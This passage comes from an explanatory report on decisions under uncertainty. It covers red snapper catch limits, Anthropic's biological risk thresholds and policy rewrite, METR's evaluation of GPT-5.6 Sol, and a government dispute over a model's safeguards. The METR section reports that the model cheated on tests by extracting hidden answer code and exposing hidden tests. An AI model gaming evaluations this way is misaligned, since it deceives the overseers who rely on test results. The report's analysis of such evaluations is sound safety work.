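The buffer between the two figures grew from under 3% to 40%. If the committee had believed the reported error of 11%, the formula would have given a buffer of about 6% at a 30% risk of overfishing. A 40% buffer at the same risk implies a standard deviation of nearly 1, which means the estimated limit could easily be off by a factor of two and a half in either direction. The buffer came from taking the two limits from different data, not from members estimating an error that large, though some members did want a wider buffer because of the uncertainty.

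Five of the committee's 24 members had worked on the count, and all five abstained from the vote on its reliability. No more than three members abstained or were absent in either of the votes on catch, so at least two of the five must have voted. The margin was one vote, so they could have decided the acceptable catch, whichever way they voted. That September the committee adopted voting procedures that allow members to recuse themselves. According to the Gulf Council (2021), it also agreed that the count's investigators could vote on whether a separate study by the firm LGL Ecological Associates was the best available science for the region it covered.

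Some members opposed each change, so a consensus rule would have kept both old limits. Majority voting let the committee recommend new ones, but an 11 to 10 vote is weak evidence that 15.4 million pounds was the right figure. The committee limited its advice to 2021 and thought it should revisit the numbers soon.

### Why the quota did not triple

The American Sportfishing Association (2021), a trade group, complained that the advice "largely ignored" the count. The complaint was fair as applied to the acceptable catch, which came from the longline survey. But even a perfectly accurate count would not have justified tripling the quota.

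A stock's sustainable catch depends on how many fish it adds each year, as well as how many it contains. Suppose a stock stays the same size while people catch 4 million fish a year. Its annual surplus is 4 million fish whether it contains 40 million or 110 million, but that is 10% of the smaller stock and only 3.6% of the larger one. The snapper stock was recovering, but decades of data on catches and trends limit estimates of its productivity in a similar way. Lorenzen said the count had changed the picture from a small, highly productive stock to a large, less productive one. He expected the sustainable catch to change only moderately.

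Many of the newly counted fish also lived where the boats didn't usually fish. The federal analysis suggested that 40% to 70% of the stock was fished little or not at all each year. Genetic studies indicated that young snapper tend to stay near where they were born, so fish on the open bottom might not quickly replace those caught on reefs. Eggleston thought the open bottom might be an unofficial reserve for breeding fish. Boats could move there if the limit rose, but Smith's projections did not account for this.

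The Gulf Council accepted both recommendations and asked the committee to look at them again. According to Mississippi-Alabama Sea Grant, scientists later used the revised count to produce new catch advice.

### State and federal pounds

Survey teams estimate private anglers' catch by asking people how often they went fishing, interviewing some of them at the dock, and multiplying the number of trips by the average catch. NOAA runs a federal survey, and the Gulf states run their own. Since 2020, each of the five states has set the season for its private anglers and used its survey to track how much of its quota remains.

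The surveys give different totals for the same fishing. The catch limits the committee recommended in 2021 were in the units of an old federal telephone survey, which NOAA had already replaced with a mail survey. If a state's survey estimate is half what the telephone survey's would have been, anglers under a 150,000-pound quota can land 300,000 pounds in the units scientists used to set the quota.

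The lower state figure may be accurate, but scientists cannot just switch to it for this year's catch, because the stock assessment also contains decades of past catches. If those were overestimated too, correcting them could reduce the estimated size of the stock, and therefore the catch limit. Council staff said in 2021 that changing the units would require a new assessment.

In April 2021 the Council approved a conversion ratio for each state, developed by the states and NOAA (Gulf Council 2021, report). Alabama and Mississippi stood to lose the most, because their surveys found less than half the federal total. Four months later the Council voted 11 to 4 to request an independent assessment of how best to calibrate the surveys (Gulf Council 2021, minutes). The ratios did not take effect until 2023.

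During the delay, anglers in those two states could land more than twice their quota, as measured in the assessment's units, without exceeding it in their own state's survey. That put extra pressure on a stock still under a rebuilding plan. Any estimate of the extra catch depends on which survey is right, so the two sides had no agreed measure of the delay's harm to the stock.

The conversion also affects penalties. If a state exceeds its limit, the excess is deducted from its limit for the following year, according to The Outdoor Wire (2026). In the example above, converting the state's landings would put the state 150,000 pounds over its limit and reduce the next year's limit to zero. In June 2026 the Council considered more flexible deduction rules but made no final decision.

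### Still waiting for the assessment

The assessment was supposed to combine the count with everything else known about red snapper, but outside experts found its model "not ready for further development" without considerable additional work, according to the Southeast Fisheries Science Center's *SEDAR 74 Review* (2024). Scientists began another assessment in 2024 under SEDAR, the regional programme for producing and reviewing stock assessments, and the Council is still waiting for it more than five years after the two votes. The schedule from SEDAR (2024), updated in 2026, set the expert review for 22 to 25 September 2026 and delivery of the completed report to the Council for 23 October.

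Fishing has continued under annual limits. In 2026 the federal season for charter boats was 19 days longer than in 2025, according to NOAA Fisheries. *Florida extends Gulf red snapper season with 8 additional harvest days* (Sutton, 2026) reports that Florida added eight days to its autumn season for recreational anglers. American courts can also intervene, whereas nobody could rely on a court to do so in the southern bluefin dispute. *Fishermen prepared for the longest red snapper season in recent memory* (Goodman, Wieffering and Lum, 2026) reports that a federal judge blocked a plan to loosen the rules for red snapper in the Atlantic.

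The law required a catch limit, which prevented the kind of gap that opened at South Georgia, but it did not settle how many snapper there are or how many are caught. It also gave everyone a reason to fight over the catch data. The committee raised the acceptable catch by only 2% even after seeing a count nearly three times the official figure, while a conversion ratio could cut a state's quota by more than half.

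The data are still changing. NOAA has tested a redesigned version of its mail survey, and SEDAR (2026) expected revised estimates of fishing effort in August 2026. Alabama and Mississippi are adopting Louisiana's survey method, which will alter their historical catch estimates. A Gulf Council (2026) presentation therefore lists red snapper for another assessment in 2028.

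## Anthropic's biological risk thresholds, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, adopted a policy of treating a model as though it had crossed a danger threshold unless staff could show that it was well below that threshold. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons, including biological ones. In February 2026 it was still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, and it rewrote the policy.

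### The policy in May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, set two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model would reach CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to get and use such weapons. It would reach CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme with its own experts.

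A model below CBRN-3 needed only Anthropic's baseline safeguards, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model at CBRN-3 needed ASL-3, which protects against misuse and against theft of the model's *weights* by criminals and other non-state groups. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards.

Staff had to test a model thoroughly if it was notably more capable than the last one they had fully tested, or if six months of improvements had built up. To keep the model at ASL-2, they had to identify the most likely ways someone could misuse it and obtain strong evidence from tests that it lacked the necessary capabilities. They tested versions without safety training, because that training can make a model refuse tasks it is able to do. They also had to show that a realistic attacker could not elicit those capabilities, and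 forecast how much the model might improve before the next round of testing.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the case was strong enough. Before releasing the model, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. They would normally use outside experts' comments to improve later assessments, and would probably seek comments before a decision only when the stakes were high. No outsider could block a decision the way Russia blocked the toothfish limit, but the two people who judged the evidence worked for a company that wanted to sell the model.

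### Why Anthropic had to rule the danger out

Under this policy, the stricter ASL-3 safeguards were compulsory unless staff could show that a model was not dangerous. Staff also had to check that the model did not need safeguards stronger than ASL-3.

Danger is easier to rule out in a weak model than in a strong one. If a model cannot answer basic questions about a laboratory task, it almost certainly cannot coach a beginner through it. But a model that answers them all may still be a poor coach, because laboratory work takes more than knowledge. As models improve, these tests therefore stop supporting a claim of safety well before they support a claim of danger. Anthropic expected this, and warned in a footnote that it might spend a substantial period unable to rule out the risk from models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

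A rule like this makes sense when safeguards cause little loss themselves. In the earlier invented example, releasing a dangerous system causes a loss of 100 and withholding a safe one causes a loss of 10. A third option could be to release the system with safeguards that cause a loss of 1 and prevent nine tenths of the harm.

| Probability of danger | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Withhold |
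|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 30% | 30 | 4 | 7 |

Experts who put the probability that a model is dangerous at 5% and at 30% would both choose safeguards, because safeguards would be worthwhile at any probability above about 1%. A company can rarely be confident that the probability is lower than that for a capable model.

### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but warned that models in the near future might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the safeguards for that reason. The company then released Opus 4 under ASL-3.

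When Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, it said it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. It had ruled out the need for anything stronger. Anthropic said it would keep testing the model and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. This was a reason to doubt that the model was safely below CBRN-3, but it did not show that the model could guide a novice through the whole process of producing a weapon.

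Sixteen months later, Anthropic gave a more reassuring assessment of Opus 4. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that the company considered Opus 4 and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 too weak to meaningfully help a skilled user carry out dangerous biological research. The caution of May 2025 may still have been necessary, because CBRN-3 concerned people with basic training, and a model of little use to an expert could still help a beginner a great deal.

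The ASL-3 safeguards rely heavily on *classifiers*, separate AI systems that read users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic designed them to stop long, step-by-step assistance, and accepted that they would not block every commonly available fact. It particularly wanted to prevent universal *jailbreaks*, methods that repeatedly get around the safeguards. It acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions.

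To protect its model weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. If a model's weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and no more than 10 gigabytes could leave each hour, a thief would need more than four days to copy them, giving security staff time to notice.

### A trial that reassures some readers and not others

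The most direct way to measure *uplift*, how much better people do with an AI system than without it, is to give two groups the same laboratory task and let only one group use AI. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

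About 95% of the novices with AI failed to complete the sequence, and as a group they did no better than people using ordinary internet searches. Someone worried about novices could find this reassuring, because AI's good results on written biology tests had evidently not made beginners competent in the laboratory.

But nine successes are too few to measure the effect precisely. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, which would nearly double the completion rate. If AI doubled the rate, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about one time in four. Researchers would need more than 600 novices to detect a doubling four times out of five.

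Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the individual tasks, which gave them more successes to work with. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a lower chance of success, no effect, and more than a doubling. They decided on this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

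A small gain on each task can compound over a sequence. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of three independent tasks. The chance of completing all three is 12.5%. If AI raises each chance by a factor of 1.4, to 70%, the chance of completing all three rises to 34%, or 2.7 times as high. The trial found no such rise in completions, but it could easily have missed one.

If the post-hoc estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it implies about an 85% chance that AI helped at all and a 13% chance that it at least doubled success on a typical task. Two readers could accept every number in the paper, agree that a doubling would be dangerous, and still disagree about whether to act, if one would act at a 9% probability of danger and the other would wait for 33%. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but it would not settle which standard to use, and the policy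 uses the phrase "significantly help" without specifying how much help is too much.

The models were also out of date when the results appeared. By 10 February 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Because newer models are usually more capable, a large effect with the older models would probably still have justified concern about the new ones, but finding little effect cannot show that the new ones are safe.

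Anthropic said in February that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial, which it did not name. It said the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of the policy on 24 February and admitted that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high, a situation Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity".

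Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade competitors and governments to act as well, but it found that its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. Anthropic could impose ASL-3 on itself because it could not rule out the danger. A competitor could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still reply that nobody had shown its own model to be dangerous. How much evidence a company needs also depends on what safeguards would cost it. If the harm would cost 100, and perfect safeguards would cost one company 1 and another 10, the first should apply them once the probability of harm exceeds 1%, but the second only once it exceeds 10%. Evidence that puts the probability at 5% would therefore persuade only the first company.

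Anthropic attributed the rewrite partly to ambiguity. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some safeguards for future models might be impossible for any company to provide alone. The research institute RAND, for example, had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against the kind of weapons that CBRN-3 had covered. But it dropped the general rule of treating a threshold as passed whenever staff could not rule that out. Instead, Anthropic would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, discussing whether it believed it had crossed each threshold.

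Under the industry recommendations, developers still have to argue convincingly that they have contained the risk. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually judge those arguments, but it does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve the risk assessment. The board and the Trust must also approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already pose. In that case the Trust can stop Anthropic from going ahead. Anthropic requires an outside review only when a report both covers what it calls a "highly capable" model and withholds information important to judging the risk. In April it gave the Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers, but the reviewers can only publish their criticisms.

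### The changed commitment to pause

The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 2.2 was similar. If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready when a model needed them, Anthropic could use equally strong interim measures, but otherwise it had to withdraw the model or even delete its weights. It also could not keep training equally capable models until its security met the standard.

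Version 3.0 makes the promise to delay depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that only it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and it cannot yet argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. Outside these two cases, Anthropic argued, a careful company that stopped alone could let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen.

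Uncertainty once increased Anthropic's obligations but now reduces them. In May 2025, Anthropic's uncertainty about whether Opus 4 was dangerous was enough to require ASL-3. Under version 3.0, the company is free to continue if it doesn't know what competitors have built, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger the promise on its own either, because the promise covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that could greatly speed up research. Anthropic reportedly says in its stock-market filing that this research threshold has been met (Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026)).

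The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* summarised the change as a refusal to stop developing a dangerous model once a competitor had released one as good or better. That is too strong, because the policy does not force Anthropic to continue. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it chose. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has since done so, postponing the training of its next model from November 2026 to January for safety reasons. But outsiders can hold a company to account more easily when it has promised to pause than when it is only free to.

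The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concedes that Anthropic was right to admit the change in advance, but argues that it still broke promises people had relied on, which makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and notes that Anthropic can change it at any time. He relays Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not follow the rules it wants for everyone, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

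Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes inside Anthropic, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. The company had also found that its old rules pushed it to build better safeguards, and it hopes that public goals will do the same without requiring the impossible. Nathan Calvin later criticized Anthropic, in part for dropping its commitment to slow down. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei replied by listing sacrifices the company had made, including aggressively filtering biology questions and delaying a model called Mythos. The blogger agreed that the sacrifices were substantial. They are evidence that Anthropic sometimes chooses caution, but they don't show that it is bound to do so.

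Ambiguous test results alone do not justify weakening the commitment. Anthropic already had a rule for them, and used it to decide quickly on Opus 4, with a burden the company called reasonable. The argument about competitors is more serious, and it would apply even if the tests were perfect, since a company that knew its model was dangerous might still expect a less careful rival to take its place. The weakness of this argument is that every company can make it about the others.

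### CB-1 and CB-2

Version 3 dropped the old CBRN labels and described two separate thresholds, now called CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for new ones. CB-1, which is close to the old CBRN-3, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic has responded to its uncertainty about this threshold by keeping the ASL-3 safeguards, so it no longer waits for a definite result before making decisions.

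CB-2 covers new weapons. Anthropic rewrote it on 26 May 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the later definition.

| | February 2026 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might use the model | for example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | a well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model must do | help significantly | replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
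| Possible damage | far beyond COVID-19 | comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new definition covers less severe damage but apparently requires the model to provide more help, since a model can be very useful to a team without replacing a leading specialist. Anthropic said it revised the definition to follow the threat more closely.

Two weeks later, Anthropic had to apply the definition in its June 2026 system card (the report on tests and safeguards) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

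Both statements can be true under the new wording. Under the February wording, the finding would have met or come close to the requirement for help, though it would not have shown that the resulting weapon could do damage far beyond COVID-19. This does not show that Anthropic moved the threshold to keep Mythos 5 below it, but the timing does show a weakness in a threshold that the developer can redefine alone. The southern bluefin tuna countries can also revise their formula, but each needs the agreement of governments with different interests.

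The new definition is also hard to test. A direct trial would compare teams working with the model against teams working with a world-leading specialist, and few such specialists exist. Anthropic will probably have to rely on expert judgement, which is more open to disagreement than a count of completed laboratory tasks.

Crossing CB-2 would change less than crossing CBRN-4 was meant to. In 2025 Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require stricter safeguards, called ASL-4, which it had not yet defined. For CB-2, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share advice on early detection with policymakers. It already seems to be doing part of this. By September it had tightened its rules on a wider range of biology questions for its newer models, and it had blocked some researchers even though it could not always tell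 weapons work from legitimate medical research.

Much therefore depends on whether the safeguards work, and Anthropic did not apply them everywhere. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 11 months the biological classifiers did not cover exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in its August *Risk Report* (2026) and downgraded its February verdict. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, which limits the danger. But a developer can either rule out a threshold or apply safeguards because it cannot rule it out, and Anthropic had done neither for those exchanges.

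Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest, and it left the biological thresholds unchanged. Anthropic revised its separate list of safety goals in October. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic had built an automated system that searches for jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay people to find such flaws. Anthropic declared the goal achieved on 6 October, almost three months early, based on its own comparison of the findings.

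## Measuring whether a model can automate AI research

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay covers only models that could greatly speed up research, so somebody has to judge the size of the speedup. The concern is that a model able to do AI research could help build its own successor, leaving people less time to prepare safeguards. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three estimates, the largest more than 20 times the smallest. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

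### The time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of more than 100 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays experts to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The model then attempts each task six times.

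Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to this decline, using the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the model's results. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) hours.

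The curve doesn't show how much success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear goals and no need to know a company's existing code.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks have since become almost too easy to measure the most capable models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

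### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the result without doing so.

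| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. At 11.3 hours, the model would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, it could succeed half the time on tasks that take a human nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

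An invented example shows how the scoring rule alone can do this. Suppose a model makes ten runs at two-hour tasks and solves nine without cheating. In ten runs at 16-hour tasks, it solves four, fails two and cheats on four.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 4 of 10 | 12 hours |
| discard | 4 of 6 | 42 hours |
| count as successes | 8 of 10 | 560 hours |

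Once the model passes more than half of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time is longer than any it attempted. The horizon then has to be extrapolated, and a single run can change the estimate greatly. If the testers discard the cheating runs, one more success among the remaining six would raise the estimate from 42 hours to about 4,750, and one fewer would lower it to 16. If they count cheating as failure, one more success would give 16 hours and one fewer would give 9. METR's interval is also much wider when it discards the cheating runs, with an upper end almost 900 times the lower, compared with 8 times when it counts them as failures.

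Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated can understate its ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Discarding the run assumes that the model would have done as well on it as on the others, and discarding such runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR also thinks the rate of cheating depends partly on how it words the instructions, so repeating the same tasks would not settle much. Testers need more long tasks and tasks that are harder to cheat on.

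### How METR reached a conclusion anyway

METR set the three values aside rather than arguing that all of them were safe. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

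The argument also depends on existing models being unable to automate AI research. METR had a reason to believe this from its earlier work on Claude Opus 4.6. That model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of science.

The reasoning is sound enough for a single release. Its weakest part is the trend, because extrapolating from it assumes that a new model will resemble its predecessors, which is what testing is meant to check. The benchmark scores could reveal a sudden jump, but METR got them from the developer.

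The reasoning also gets weaker each time someone reuses it, because a series of models can cross a threshold without any of them looking much better than the one before. In November 2025, METR called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. Seven months later, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times as long.

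OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found it slightly reassuring that the cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught related incidents. If a later model showed much less cheating, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, so a cleaner test result could be harder to trust.

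As of 2 September 2026, the latest entry in the log of METR's published horizons was from May, for Mythos Preview, and there was no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR publishes a value only when it considers that value reliable.

### Anthropic's threshold and its staff survey

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Measuring that pace is hard, and so is working out how much of any increase AI caused. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI sees a faster trend from early 2024 in its capabilities index, which combines 37 benchmarks. That was a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, so progress can evidently speed up for other reasons.

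In February 2026 Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Five did not initially choose the lowest-risk answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

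METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR also criticised the survey's design. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 2% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Those two people would have disagreed about what to do in the invented example about releasing a dangerous system, where the break-even point was 9%.

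Anthropic told staff in the survey's introduction that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and it followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw only summaries of those conversations and found no sign of strong pressure in them. Its earlier trials with software developers also made it sceptical that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work.

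METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own tests and the model's months in public use. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down.

Later judgements relied heavily on comparisons with other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rated the model's research abilities as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. It added that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and had not crossed the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

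Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the model's effect on research as "in line with current trends" and reports that METR's testing was consistent with this. But the trend itself could be getting steeper, so the comparison does not rule out a doubling over several releases. If Techkoll is right that Anthropic's stock-market filing treats the research threshold as met, the company has either changed its assessment since then or is using a different definition in the filing.

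METR also objected to the February report on the grounds that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up massively even with people still choosing the direction. The same objection applies to METR's own June conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the company's own figures show

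In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The index does not measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

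Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used another of the company's figures. Staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. They asked whether it would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, that happens if

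*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, *e* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's index, and *c* is how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms. They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They set *c* at 6.5, so making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. *e* therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

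Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no conclusive benefit to engineers. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At the threshold of 15% per point, staff would have become more than nine times as productive. The conclusion holds even if the survey greatly overstates the gain, because a more accurate figure would be further below the threshold.

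It is more sensitive to *r*. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency now grows tenfold a year. With research inputs still tripling, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% that the staff survey implies. If the true productivity gain were only twofold, the 9% would drop to about 4%, below both thresholds, so how much the survey exaggerates could matter after all. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they were, which would push the threshold back up.

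The calculation also doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, because the pace of progress could double once without continuing to accelerate. But making researchers four times as productive would not necessarily double the pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If researchers' share of the cost reflects their contribution to research, and computing power stays fixed, a fourfold gain in their productivity would multiply total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, and it would take an eightfold gain to double it.

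Todd similarly thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough for a large acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Cunningham and colleagues are less sure about the future because they expect each additional point of capability to add more to research than the last. They cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

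Outsiders cannot check most of these figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues want the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much the companies spend running AI models for their own research. They also propose randomised trials to measure how much a more capable model raises productivity, which would replace the staff's guesses.

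## Claude Fable 5: a government and a developer disagree about a test

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models three days after their release. The department and the company agreed that researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, but disagreed about how dangerous this was. Outsiders could not check the evidence in this case either. Both models were unavailable to the public for more than two weeks while the department and the company negotiated.

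### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was the public version, with classifiers to block dangerous requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

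A week before Fable 5's release, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order states that its testing provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence. Anthropic let the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

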